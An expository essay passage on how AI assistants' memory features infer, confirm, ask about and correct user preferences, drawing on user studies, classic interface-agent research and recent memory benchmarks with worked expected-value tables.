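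An inference applied in the wrong context is also hard to correct by collecting more observations of the same kind. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory. A doctoral student who worked on combustion said his old questions about it kept turning up in unrelated course material. More questions about combustion would only have strengthened the association. Chats about his other courses would have been better evidence, because they would have shown where combustion didn't matter.

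Sometimes the new context is that the user wants something different today. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed eight people about the memory of AI companions, which are chatbots people use for company or role-play. One participant had asked her companion for something iced to cool down, and in its next message it still reminded her not to have anything cold. No number of past conversations about cold drinks would have made this reminder right, because she had just said what she wanted.

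More observations are least useful when an inference is true but unwanted, because they only make a tool more certain of something the user wants it to leave alone. One of Monteiro's participants felt that an accurate inference from legal records about gender identity was "a little bit of a violation". Another didn't want unpublished research directions to appear in a profile.

Participants were less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they also found them surprising. They gave these an average comfort rating of 1.74 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for intrusive inferences they expected. Only 12 inferences were in the expected group, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the difference suggests that users might mind less if they knew what an assistant could work out from their chats.

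Whether an inference was unwanted also depended on who would use it. Participants' average comfort rating was 3.75 for the AI company using an inference to improve later conversations, but 2.58 for advertisers using it and 2.34 for outside tools acting on it. So a user may be comfortable with a chatbot using an inferred preference to decide how to talk to her, but object to an agent using it to decide what to buy.

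Monteiro's figures give a rough idea of how many problems more accurate inference could prevent. Participants rated 34 inferences inaccurate and another 23 to 38 accurate but uncomfortable or not useful, depending on how far those last two groups overlap. A tool that made no mistakes would still have left roughly half of the problems in place. The real share could well be lower, because the tool had picked half of the inferences for their sensitivity.

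### Is the user always right?

A user can be wrong about her own habits. She may believe she rarely asks for short answers when the log shows she does most days. She may also reject an accurate inference because it is unflattering, or accept a vague one because it is pleasant. None of these studies compared people's descriptions of their habits with independent records, so they can't show how common such mistakes are.

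*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides some evidence on how consistent people are. Ten participants came back three days later and repeated 75 of their comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had originally thought one answer much better and 59% when they had thought it only slightly better. Like the film viewers who rated the same film differently, some of these people would have given a system different evidence on a different day.

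The researchers also trained their own model on other participants' choices. It correctly predicted 72.8% of strong preferences among people outside its training data, close to those people's own consistency of 74%. These figures don't establish that a model can predict what a user wants about as well as she can.

The comparison doesn't support this. The 74% comes from only 46 repeated comparisons, so it could easily be off by more than ten points. The model also did well mainly by learning what people in general like, such as clear headings and longer answers. Those general preferences can help a developer write a popular answer, but an assistant can't infer from them whether a particular user wants it to remember that she is trying to lose weight.

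How much the user's word should count also depends on the type of claim. "She asked for a short answer on 14 of the last 16 occasions" is about the past, and a complete log is better evidence for it than her memory. "She likes short answers" is about her tastes, which she usually knows best, though she can be wrong. "Keep her answers short from now on" is an instruction, and evidence that it would suit her doesn't show that she gave it.

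Suppose the log showed that the participant who said "I only asked you one time" had asked three times. She would have been wrong about the number, but she could still reasonably refuse to let the assistant treat her as someone who always wants the same thing.

### Why a habit isn't consent

A standing preference affects future answers without further input from the user, so the assistant needs the user's agreement as well as good evidence. Someone who orders a takeaway every Friday may be trying to stop. After fifty Fridays, an assistant would have little doubt about the habit, but it still wouldn't have permission to place the next order or fill their Friday suggestions with takeaways.

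*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* makes a similar distinction, warning that a predicted preference isn't consent to collect, keep or disclose personal information. Guo and colleagues further divide permission into letting a system keep a piece of information, use it in a particular situation, or mention it openly. A user who agrees to one hasn't necessarily agreed to the others. The architect might be glad for her assistant to remember that she likes short client emails and to write them that way, but less glad if it announced "I've kept this brief, as you prefer for clients" while she was sharing her screen with a client.

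Monteiro's participants knew they had typed the messages, but many had done so to finish a task and didn't regard this as permission to draw lasting conclusions about them. Their view conflicts with the argument that users consent when they type something into a chatbot they know has a memory.

Some users don't know that a system will remember what they say after a conversation ends. Two of Zhang's interviewees believed that ChatGPT's memory worked only within a single conversation, and another had switched the feature on but never opened the page for managing it. A user who types "short answer, please" and thinks the chat will be forgotten hasn't agreed to short answers in every future conversation.

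The stronger objection is that memory would be pointless if users had to agree to everything. People also complain when an assistant forgets. One of Guo's interviewees had to give the same instructions and materials again during an image-generation task, and one of Monteiro's said she could put up with being "a little creeped out" if the memory saved her time. Across the 215 inferences, participants were generally more comfortable with those they found useful.

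An assistant can respect the user's authority and still act on a low-stakes, reversible guess without asking, as long as it doesn't record the guess as her standing instruction and drops it when she objects. It should drop the guess even if the evidence supports it. For example, if she rejects the inference that she prefers short answers and turns out to be mistaken, she will notice and can easily ask for them again, whereas overruling her would leave her with a rule she has already refused.

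The assistant can still show her the evidence. It might point out that she asked for a short answer 14 of the last 16 times and let her decide whether to keep the preference, limit it to cooking or reject it. On a shared account, her answer should apply only to her, because her father may want short answers even if she doesn't.

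## When should a system ask before it widens a preference?

An assistant should ask before it turns a few requests into a rule that will shape many later answers, especially if the user is unlikely to notice when the rule is wrong. For a single low-risk answer, it should usually make its best guess or leave the answer unchanged. The earlier threshold was for choosing between acting on a preference and not acting on it. Asking is a third option. It can settle in seconds what might take weeks of requests to establish, but the user has to stop and reply.

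### Suggesting, acting and asking

*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes two programs, one for email and one for calendars, that learn by watching the user. Each program predicts what the user will do in a new situation by comparing it with stored ones. It also calculates its confidence in the prediction, which is higher when the closest stored situations are very similar to the new one and the user mostly did the same thing in them.

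The program compares its confidence with two thresholds. If its confidence is above the lower, "tell-me" threshold, it suggests an action. If it is also above the higher, "do-it" threshold, the program acts without asking. Below both, it does nothing. The user sets the thresholds separately for each kind of action, so she can require more confidence for actions that are harder to reverse. For example, she might set fairly low thresholds for filing messages and very high ones for deleting them.

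This confidence score isn't a probability, so the method doesn't show where the thresholds should be. Schiaffino and Amandi (2006), in *Personalizing user–agent interaction*, also object that confidence in a suggestion doesn't show whether the user wanted one at all. Someone with two clashing meetings may want only a warning, because she would rather sort out the clash herself. The paper also criticizes such systems for using the same thresholds for every action, but the 1993 programs don't do this.

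Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), derived the thresholds from costs and benefits. His example is LookOut, a program that reads an email as the user opens it and estimates the probability that she will want to schedule something. It then waits, asks whether she wants help, or opens her calendar and fills in an appointment. For each option, Horvitz assigns one value for when the user has the goal and another for when she doesn't, and weights them by probability:

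expected value = p × value if she has the goal + (1 − p) × value if she doesn't

LookOut chooses the option with the highest expected value. Asking usually does less harm than taking an unwanted action, but it is less convenient than taking the right action without asking. Asking therefore tends to be best when the probability that the user wants the action is between a threshold for asking and a higher one for acting. Users can give LookOut their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly.

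### What one question is worth

The same rule works for the cook who asked for a short answer about an egg. Suppose that correctly shortening her next answer is worth 1, wrongly shortening it costs 2, and a question costs 0.3 whatever she replies. Leaving the answer at its usual length counts as 0. If p is the probability that she has a standing preference for short answers, the expected values are:

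act: p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 = 3p − 2

ask: p × 1 − 0.3 = p − 0.3

The second line assumes that she says yes if she has the preference and no if she doesn't, and that the assistant does as she says. Under these assumptions, asking never leads to a wrongly shortened answer.

Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.3. Acting is better than asking when 3p − 2 is greater than p − 0.3, that is, when p is above 0.85. The table uses the probabilities from the yes-or-no model, in which one user in ten has the preference and each request triples the odds.

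| Requests so far | Probability | Do nothing | Ask | Act | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0 | −0.05 | −1.25 | Do nothing |
| 2 | 50% | 0 | 0.20 | −0.50 | Ask |
| 3 | 75% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.25 | Ask |
| 4 | 90% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Act |

Three requests were enough for the assistant to act when it couldn't ask. Now that it can, it should wait for a fourth before acting without asking, because after three requests the risk of a mistake still outweighs the inconvenience of a question.

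The result depends on how much the question bothers her. If her hands are wet and a question carries a penalty of 0.6, asking is best only when the probability is between 60% and 70%. Two requests leave it below that range and a third takes it above, so the assistant should do nothing after two and act after three. If the penalty is more than about 0.67, asking is never the best option. Horvitz similarly argues that the threshold for acting should rise when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted action then does more harm. He also found that people wanted more time with longer emails before LookOut offered help, and he built that delay into the program.

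### If the rule will be used ten times

LookOut asks about one appointment, but a preference that a chatbot saves can affect every later conversation. Suppose the assistant will use the cook's preference ten times, and that she never corrects a mistake. If it asks, it asks only once:

act: 10 × (3p − 2) = 30p − 20

ask: 10p − 0.3

Asking is now better than doing nothing whenever p is above 0.03, and acting is better than asking only when p is above 0.985.

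| Requests so far | Probability | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2.20 | −12.50 |
| 2 | 50% | 4.70 | −5.00 |
| 3 | 75% | 7.20 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 90% | 8.70 | 7.00 |
| 5 | 96.4% | 9.34 | 8.93 |
| 6 | 98.8% | 9.58 | 9.63 |

Asking is best from the first request to the fifth. The burden of a question stays the same while the possible harm from a wrong rule grows from 2 to 20, so even a 4% chance of being wrong justifies asking.

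This depends heavily on the assumption that errors go uncorrected. If the cook notices the first wrongly shortened answer and cancels the rule, the harm from a wrong guess is 2 instead of 20. The threshold for acting without asking then falls to 85%, and the assistant can act after four requests, as it could for a single use. An assistant should therefore be more willing to ask when users can't see the error, such as a charge missing from a mortgage comparison.

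Taken literally, the formula also justifies asking before the cook has made any request, because the 10% prior is already above 3%. It would also justify asking about many other preferences that one user in ten might have, such as bullet points or metric units, and few users would want to answer all those questions before they start. The formula also leaves out what the assistant could learn by waiting, since the cook's next request may add evidence without a question. Her first request helps the assistant choose which questions might be worth her time.

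### When "yes" means very little

The calculations so far assume that the cook's answer is reliable. But some people say yes to whatever a question proposes, a tendency that survey researchers call acquiescence. Similarly, Cosley and colleagues found that users' film ratings moved towards the predictions the system showed them. A question such as "Would you like me to keep my answers short?" also contains a prediction, and agreeing with it takes less effort than considering whether it is right.

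Suppose that everyone with the preference says yes, but some people without it do too. The figures in the first column are invented.

| Users without the preference who say yes | Probability after one request and a "yes" | Probability after two requests and a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 77% | 91% |
| 30% | 53% | 77% |
| 90% | 27% | 53% |

If 30% of users without the preference say yes, a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, which makes it barely stronger evidence than one more ordinary request. After one request and a "yes", the probability that the user has the preference is only 53%, below the 67% needed to act on it. After two requests, asking before a single use is worth −0.10, down from 0.20 with reliable answers, so the assistant should wait.

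The last row represents users who approve prompts out of habit. Someone who has seen many prompts may answer "yes" because it is the quickest way back to what she was doing. Her approval then carries almost no information. Neither Horvitz nor Maes and Kozierok measured how often this happens, but it gives designers a reason to consider more than the time each question takes, because needless questions can make users' answers to important ones less reliable later.

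### A question about scope

Suppose the architect asks for a short email to a client, and the assistant replies "Shall I keep all your emails short?" Based on that one request, there is a 70% chance that she wants brevity only for clients. If so, she should say no. An assistant that takes her "no" as a rejection of the whole preference would discard the correct, narrower rule that her emails to clients should be short. A "yes" wouldn't show whether she also wants short reports.

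A better question states what the assistant observed, the rule it proposes and a choice of scopes. The assistant might write, "You asked for a short email to this client. Should I aim for brevity in this email only, all client emails, or everything you write?" The user should also be able to reject these options or describe another scope, since they may want brevity in all their email but not in their reports. Choosing a scope counts as confirmation, which means explicit agreement to both the preference and its scope.

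The observation lets her say that the request came from someone else or was a special case. The proposed rule shows what would change. The scope options let her agree to part of the rule, and they make habitual approval less damaging because no option is simply "yes". People can still tap the first option without reading it, so the assistant should put the narrowest first and leave all of them unselected.

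Fleming and Cohen (1998), in *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*, designed an email agent along these lines. In their example, the agent has learned to file messages from David Fleming in one folder and messages with the subject "Hockey pool" in another. When a message arrives from David Fleming with the subject "Hockey pool", the two folders get scores of 2.272 and 2.201, too close for a clear choice. The MIT programs would probably have done nothing, but this agent can ask the user. It shows both folders and explains that the user filed 95% of past messages from this sender in the first and all past messages with this subject in the second.

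If the user picks the hockey folder, the agent proposes two rules, one for messages with that subject from David Fleming and one for messages with that subject from anyone. She can accept or edit either rule, or reject both. Because she sees both the narrow and broad versions, she doesn't have to imagine the possible scopes. Fleming and Cohen present this as a design with worked examples and report no trial with users, so it is unclear whether people would read the two rules closely enough to tell them apart.

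A question is also easier to answer about a real case. If the assistant waits until the architect starts an email to a colleague, it can ask whether she wants that one short too, and she doesn't have to predict what she will want in emails she hasn't thought about. She may not have a settled preference, since people sometimes form one only when asked. If she chooses "everything you write" and then asks the assistant to expand the next two reports, those requests are better evidence about reports than her answer was.

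### Asking first, announcing or leaving a page

An assistant can also save the rule immediately, tell the user, and offer an undo button. Claude Code's message "Saved 2 memories" is a simple version of this, although the user has to open the notes to change them. The assistant could instead save the rule without announcing it and list it on a page the user can check later, much like ChatGPT's memory summary. Maes and Kozierok's programs similarly kept a list of every action they had taken automatically, and the user could mark any of them as something not to do again.

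These approaches interrupt the user less than a question does, but they require her to find the mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of the users who don't want a rule notice an announcement and undo the rule in time, while only 5% find it on a summary page before it does any harm. An announcement costs the user 0.05 and the page costs her nothing. For a rule that the assistant will use ten times, the expected values are:

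| Method | After two requests | After six requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 4.70 | 9.58 |
| Announce, with an undo button | −1.05 | 9.68 |
| List on a summary page | −4.50 | 9.65 |
| Save without telling the user | −5.00 | 9.63 |

Doing nothing is worth 0 in both columns. After two requests, only asking does better than that. After six, all four methods have nearly the same value, with an announcement slightly ahead. An undo button therefore works well for catching occasional mistakes in well-supported rules, but poorly when a rule has little evidence behind it.

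Summary pages also work only if users open them, and one of Zhang's interviewees never had. A page can still show users what an assistant has stored, but a designer shouldn't count a rule as approved just because it has been on the page for a month.

The same goes for an announced rule that the user doesn't undo. If 60% of the people who don't want a rule leave it in place, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. After two requests, silence raises the probability from 50% to 63%, which is still too low to act on. Further announcements may add nothing, because someone who doesn't read the first probably won't read the fifth. Silence is even weaker as consent, because a user who hasn't seen the announcement can't have agreed to the rule, even if the inferred preference is correct.

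If the user ignored a question from LookOut, the program waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared without scheduling anything. A chatbot could be similarly cautious by continuing to treat the preference as a one-off request until the user answers.

Fleming and Cohen's agent interrupts the user only when a question's score exceeds a "bother threshold" that she has set. It calculates the score from how close the options are, how important they are and how often it has bothered her recently. It puts other questions in a small box in the corner of the screen, which shows how many are waiting. The box works for questions that can wait, such as how the architect likes her reports formatted, but not for a decision that the assistant has to make before it sends an email.

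### What experiments have found

Recent experiments suggest that a few well-chosen questions can help, but they provide little evidence about how many a user will tolerate. Bose and colleagues found gains from five questions using simulated users, so their results don't account for annoyance. Shenfeld and colleagues had real volunteers make 15 choices, but those volunteers had signed up to compare replies and weren't trying to finish other work.

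The benchmark by Li and colleagues, published in October 2026, is closer to everyday use. It follows four simulated users through 99 sessions over four months with an assistant that can search and change their records. The assistant has to work out from their reactions how much to do alone, when to contact them unprompted and how to ask for missing information. It then chooses one of several settings for each kind of behaviour.

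With no memory, the assistants chose the right setting 49.6% of the time, barely above the 45.2% expected from random choices. A file that the assistant read in full raised this to 59.2%. Three systems that searched their memories for relevant entries stayed at about 50%. The difference seems to come partly from how often the assistant's input contained a usable preference. Li's team checked a sample of cases and found one in 60 of 111 cases with the file, but in only seven of 334 with the search-based systems.

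In one case, a user objected to an unprompted reminder from the assistant. All four systems stored the objection, but only the assistant with the file saw it when next deciding whether to contact the user. It correctly chose to hold back, while the other three chose frequent contact. The same could happen with a user's answer to a question. If the assistant stores the answer but can't find it when it's needed, it will either ignore the answer or ask again.

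Repeating the question removes most of the benefit. In the example of ten uses, asking once after two requests was worth 4.70. Asking before every use lowers the value to 2, because the questions subtract 3 instead of 0.3. After a single request, asking every time is worth −0.50, so the cook would be better off if the assistant never asked. An assistant that asks about a preference therefore has to keep the answer where it will see it whenever the rule might apply.

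The benchmark also includes a case in which an assistant widened a preference without asking. During a personal task, a user told the assistant to deal with one thing at a time. The file listed this under a general heading and listed her later correction at work as a narrow exception. In a new work task, she wanted the assistant to organise several topics, but assistants built on three of the four language models chose one at a time in every repeat. Asking her whether the rule also applied at work might have prevented this. Across users whose preferences differed between the two settings, the assistant with the file got both right 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the assistant without memory.

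In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li's team tests whether memory helps assistants adapt. The team starts from earlier research on the burden of repeated questions and doesn't measure that burden itself. A language model played the users and rated how well the assistant had met their preferences, so the ratings can't show when a real person would lose patience.

In some of the results, the assistants often asked too little and guessed the rest, even when the researchers had told them exactly how a user wanted to be asked for missing information. This happened both with users who wanted one question after another and with those who wanted a structured set. Asking everyone fewer questions would make the assistant worse for these users.

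### The case against asking more

Even if each question is worthwhile on its own, a system can ask too many. Li's benchmark covers 14 kinds of behaviour, each at work and in personal life, so each user has 28 possible preferences. If each question puts a burden of 0.3 on the user, asking about all of them adds up to 8.4, more than the harm from four wrongly shortened answers. Shaikh's team had to limit Gumbo's suggestions for a similar reason. People who get this many questions are also more likely to start approving them without reading, so their later answers may be less informative than their earlier ones.

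Some people would also rather correct a mistake than answer a question. An assistant could try to learn this from their reactions, as Schiaffino and Amandi's assistant learns when users want warnings or suggestions. It records how a user responds to each kind of help, forms a hypothesis about what she wants in that situation, and treats the hypothesis as a fact once its score passes 0.5. In their example of six scheduling clashes, the user accepted a plain warning both times her boss had organised one of the meetings. By their formula, the hypothesis that she wants a plain warning in such cases could score no more than about 0.42, so the assistant wouldn't yet rely on it. But the score depends mainly on the share of all clashes that fit the pattern, so a consistent preference about a rare situation might never pass. Learning when to ask therefore needs its own evidence threshold, which can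 be set too low or too high.

These are good reasons to ask less often, but they don't justify saving broad rules without asking. Most inferred preferences never need a question, because the assistant can keep them narrow or act on them where mistakes are cheap and easy to see. The same calculation shows which ones remain:

| Situation | Probabilities at which asking is best |
|---|---|
| One use, and a mistake costs 0.1 | None |
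| One use, and a mistake costs 2 | 30% to 85% |
| One use, and a mistake costs 20 | 30% to 98.5% |
| Ten uses, a mistake costs 2, and the user corrects the first one | 3% to 85% |
| Ten uses, a mistake costs 2, and nobody corrects it | 3% to 98.5% |

If a mistake carries a penalty of only 0.1, as when the assistant changes the order of a list, a question with a penalty of 0.3 bothers the user more. Questions are most useful for rules that are broad, lasting or harmful if wrong. A rule for everything the architect writes is likely to be all three, since it would affect hundreds of documents, including planning reports in which she might not notice a missing paragraph. A rule for emails to one client affects far fewer documents, and she reads each email before it goes out.

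LookOut also avoided questions by doing less when it was unsure. If it couldn't work out which day a meeting was on, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user choose the day. The architect's assistant can similarly shorten only client emails, and ask about a wider rule only when that rule would save her enough effort to justify the interruption.

Even a well-supported preference needs the user's agreement before it becomes a lasting rule. When Fleming and Cohen's agent is confident enough, it carries out the next action immediately but marks the general rule as a proposal for the user to approve, edit or reject. If the user never reviews the proposal, a cautious assistant can leave it inactive and keep deciding case by case.

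## What happens after a wrong preference has been stored?

A wrong preference can last for months because an assistant that acts on it stops receiving most of the evidence against it. Users can correct or delete the stored preference, but the assistant may miss the correction or infer the same preference again from the same chat.

### How a preference confirms itself

Suppose the cook's chatbot stored "User prefers short answers" after her one request about an egg, when the preference was only 25% probable. Because it now shortens every answer, it can observe only whether she accepts short answers. Suppose people with the preference accept a short answer without comment 98% of the time. People without it might do so 95% of the time, because they can't see what is missing or don't think it worth asking about. An accepted answer is then very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.95,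 or about 1.03. Ten of them raise the probability from 25% to only 31%.

If the chatbot counted each answer the cook accepted as another request for brevity, with a likelihood ratio of 3, its confidence that she prefers short answers would exceed 99.99% after the same ten answers, even though she had only read what it gave her.

If a user complains by asking for more detail, the likelihood ratio is 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, which lowers the probability that they want short answers from 25% to 12%. But in this example, a user who doesn't want short answers complains about only one in 20 of them.

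Recommender systems have the same problem. A survey, *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), describes a loop in which a system learns users' preferences from their behavior, then shows them recommendations that influence what they do next. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) explains that recommending an item makes a user more likely to rate it, and the system infers her preferences from her ratings. Its estimate of her taste therefore depends partly on what it has already shown her. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that recommendations can become biased even when users' preferences stay fixed.

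The chatbot can recover some information by occasionally giving an answer of normal length. If the cook doesn't ask for a shorter answer, the probability that she prefers brevity falls from 25% to about 5%, and if she does ask, it rises to 50%. One such request is as much evidence as about 35 accepted short answers, and a user who likes brevity only has to skim a little when the longer answer appears.

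*A Bayesian Choice Model for Eliminating Feedback Loops* (2019) describes a recommender whose model accounts for users choosing only from the options they see. The recommender varies those options by Thompson sampling, which means drawing a guess about the user at random, in proportion to how probable each guess is, and acting on it. If the probability that the cook prefers shorter answers were 25%, the chatbot would shorten one answer in four. At 90% it would shorten nine in ten, so it would experiment less as it became more certain. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) cites earlier work in which a feedback loop distorted the estimates of Thompson sampling too.

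### Correcting, deleting and not mentioning

A ChatGPT user can type a correction into the memory summary, highlight a passage and correct it, or tell the chatbot that something is wrong. She may also see the option "Don't mention this again", which OpenAI says reduces future references to the information but does not delete the original source. This option suits a painful subject that keeps coming up, but it is poorly suited to correcting a wrong preference about response length, because the chatbot can act on that preference without mentioning it.

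Deleting a saved memory properly takes more work. OpenAI tells users to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and to remove it from any other chats, files and connected apps. The cook would have to find an old conversation about an egg. "Delete and turn off memory" clears the summary but keeps past chats, and if she turns memory on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from them.

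Gemini users can correct a mistake with a prompt such as "remember that I don't eat meat". Venkatachary admitted in January 2026 that a correction "might be missed sometimes", often because the prompt is ambiguous. For example, "I don't usually eat steak" leaves open whether the user wants one tonight. "Don't suggest steakhouses unless I ask" would be harder to misread, although Google doesn't promise that clear corrections always work.

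### Never real, or no longer true?

How an assistant should repair a note depends on what was wrong with it. In *HabitusMem*, Lu and colleagues distinguish a correction, which changes what the assistant believes happened, from an update, which changes its record of what the user wants now, and from a request to stop using information that may still be true.

| What the cook says | What was wrong | What the chatbot should do |
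|---|---|---|
| "I only wanted that one answer short." | The preference was never real. | Delete the rule and anything inferred from it, and treat the request as a one-off. |
| "I want more detail than I used to." | The preference was real but has changed. | Stop applying it, but keep it as history. |
| "Stop adapting my answers to my habits." | The preference may be real, but she doesn't want the chatbot to use it. | Stop using it, however strong the evidence. |

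If a chatbot records a mistaken preference as one that has changed, it keeps a false history. For example, it might record that a user liked short answers until June, then start giving her short answers again after her next hurried question.

An assistant can also create the preference it wrongly inferred. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) warns that recommenders can change what users like by steering what they consume. After a year of short answers, the cook may find long ones tiresome. Giving her an occasional long answer would show which length she prefers now, but not whether she would have come to prefer it without the chatbot.

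### When the user mentions only what happened

People often mention a change in their lives without saying how it affects what they want. Google lists failure to account for such changes among Gemini's known problems, and gives the example of suggesting an anniversary dinner for a couple who have separated.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can infer that a user's preference has changed from events the user mentions. It used six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. For example, one user enjoys Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. She mentions the job but not the new preference. The model later has to choose which of five replies the user would like best. When a preference has changed, one of the five usually fits the old preference.

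The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The questions were unusually hard because the researchers kept only those that five models had answered wrongly without the history. When the models answered wrongly, they chose the outdated preference 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. They were 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Both patterns appeared in all 25 models, but the differences are small, so outdated preferences explain only part of the low scores.

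A smaller test of two newer models isolates the problem better. It used 200 questions about changed preferences.

| What the model could read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Notes that an agent had taken on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

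Telling the models what had changed helped, but finding the right conversations for them didn't. A user who gets a new job should therefore mention the job and also say what she now wants from the assistant.

But an assistant shouldn't assume that every life event changes a preference. Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences before an event they had planned, then again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may have occurred because people don't rate things consistently. When a user starts a new job, an assistant has good reason to check an old preference, but rarely enough reason to replace it without asking.

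### Interests that last a week

Some preferences simply expire. A user planning a holiday in Lisbon wants posts about the city until she comes home. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around 200 users from more than a million anonymised social-media events. The users' interests strengthen, fade, become more specific or reverse.

The benchmark counts an explicit event that supports an interest, such as a like, as one point, and an implicit one, such as watching a video to the end, as half a point. A lasting interest requires 20 points from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence (100 events), while a short-term interest requires only three points. The researchers chose these values by trial on their own data. Even 100 views could partly reflect which videos the platform showed the user.

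They then tested eight combinations of model and memory, scored out of 100.

| Task | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Answering after a preference has changed or a short-term interest has expired | 56.9 | 79.7 |
| Ranking posts before and after a short-term interest expires | 44.9 | 60.3 |
| Moving on after recommending the same interest several times | 59.8 | 84.7 |
| Leaving out personal details that are unwelcome or that the user has ruled out | 59.7 | 83.4 |

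No type of memory was best on every task. GPT-5.5 scored 79.7 on the first task with a running text summary and 56.9 with Mem0's extracted facts. On the second task, it scored 57.7 with Mem0 and 46.2 with the summary.

### When memory is worse than none

An outdated memory can be worse than no memory. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of memory after the correct answers had reversed. An append-only memory, which keeps every entry in use, did worse than no memory in all three tests below.

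| Success after the reversal | Append-only memory | No memory | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing simulated tools | 21.0% | 30.9% | 95.0% |
| Choosing tools for real files | 20.3% | 29.8% | 95.0% |
| Following user preferences | 13.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% |

Fixed programs made the choices in these tests, so the results don't show how often a language model would follow an outdated note. TEPA prevented the harm from outdated notes, but its success rate over the whole preference test, including the periods before and after the reversal, was statistically indistinguishable from that of no memory.

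TEPA gives each record a subject, such as answer length, and a value, such as "short". It counts the observations that support the record, s, and those that conflict with it, f, and estimates the probability that it still holds as:

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA stops using a record when the estimated share of observations supporting it falls below 30% after at least five observations, or when too few recent observations support it. A record with four supporting observations would need 11 conflicting ones to fall below 30%, so the check on recent observations matters most after a sudden change. TEPA archives the old record and can restore it if the preference returns.

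These rules work only if conflicting observations reach the system. If the cook's chatbot counted her original request and ten accepted short answers as support, the formula would give her supposed preference a probability of 92%.

Removing an old record from what the model reads is safer than adding a new one beside it. *MemSyco-Bench* describes cases in which an outdated memory still influenced the answer after the agent had recognised the newer one. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, designed a score that penalises this:

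score = share of current facts used − weight × share of outdated facts used

The weight is the share of outdated facts among all the facts the scorer checks, and the score can't fall below zero. If an answer uses all four current facts and both outdated ones, it scores 67%, although a test of recall alone would give it 100%. The four language models and six memory agents tested often reused invalid memories, and the agents offered only marginal improvements.

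### Narrowing a rule before deleting it

Suppose the cook has asked for short answers on four cooking evenings and for more detail on two money questions. Across both subjects, TEPA's formula gives "short answers" a probability of 5/8, or 63%, which describes neither subject well. Splitting the record by subject gives 5/6, or 83%, for cooking and 1/4, or 25%, for money. If the system deleted the rule after a few more money questions, she would have to ask for short answers about cooking again.

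Narrowing a stored preference doesn't help if the user never had it. If the egg request came from her father, "short answers about cooking" is just as unfounded as the broader rule. The assistant should first check what evidence is left, then delete the rule if nothing still supports it and otherwise narrow it.

When new evidence arrives, the system in *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) can keep the old preference, narrow it, revise it, add another, ask the user, or quarantine the new claim. A quarantined claim can't affect replies, and the system drops it after about two weeks unless more evidence supports it. The egg request would be a good candidate for quarantine.

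One study compared systems on simulated users. Some of these users had really changed their preferences, while others had been sarcastic, made typing errors or given only weak evidence.

| System | Real changes followed | False changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 73.4% | 31.5% |
| Memory that favours recent statements | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% |

Trusting the latest statement caught the most real changes but also accepted many false ones. CAPTURE avoided most of those errors while catching nearly as many real changes, although it probably benefited from training on data from the same generator as the test data. The comparison tests the whole system, so it can't show how much narrowing or quarantine contributed.

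### Letting old guesses fade

CAPTURE also reduces its confidence in a preference as time passes without new support. At its basic rates, confidence halves in about 69 days for stable preferences, seven days for those tied to a context and a day and a half for passing goals. When the system learned these rates instead, the rates became nearly equal, and the share of real changes it followed fell by 3.1 percentage points. This supports using different rates, but the experiment didn't compare reducing confidence over time with leaving it unchanged.

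In *PreCoMem* (2026), guesses fade only if they receive no further support, and explicit events do not fade. Under this rule, a peanut allergy mentioned once would stay on record.

Fading can't remove a self-confirming preference if the system counts accepted answers as support, because every short answer the cook accepts would restart the fading period. The system should count only observations that could have turned out differently, such as her response to an answer of normal length.

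### Following a mistake back to its source

Provenance, the link from a stored preference to the observations behind it, lets a system find everything that a correction affects. If the cook says that her father made the egg request, the system should also recheck a later conclusion such as "User is impatient". *PACMI* (2026) does this by storing memories as a network. In its example, an agent learns that a hotel has sold out. It marks the old memory of the hotel as superseded, a claim based on that memory as needing verification, and a decision based on that claim as history. A related memory that the news doesn't affect stays in use.

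Provenance could also expose bad rules before anyone complains. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined 355 cases in which an agent failed with memory at a task it had solved three times without it. A language model judged that the agent had followed a wrong memory in 70 cases and had applied a valid one outside its scope in 41. Checking a memory against the event it came from can reveal both errors. These memories were lessons about tasks, though, so the findings may not apply to user preferences.

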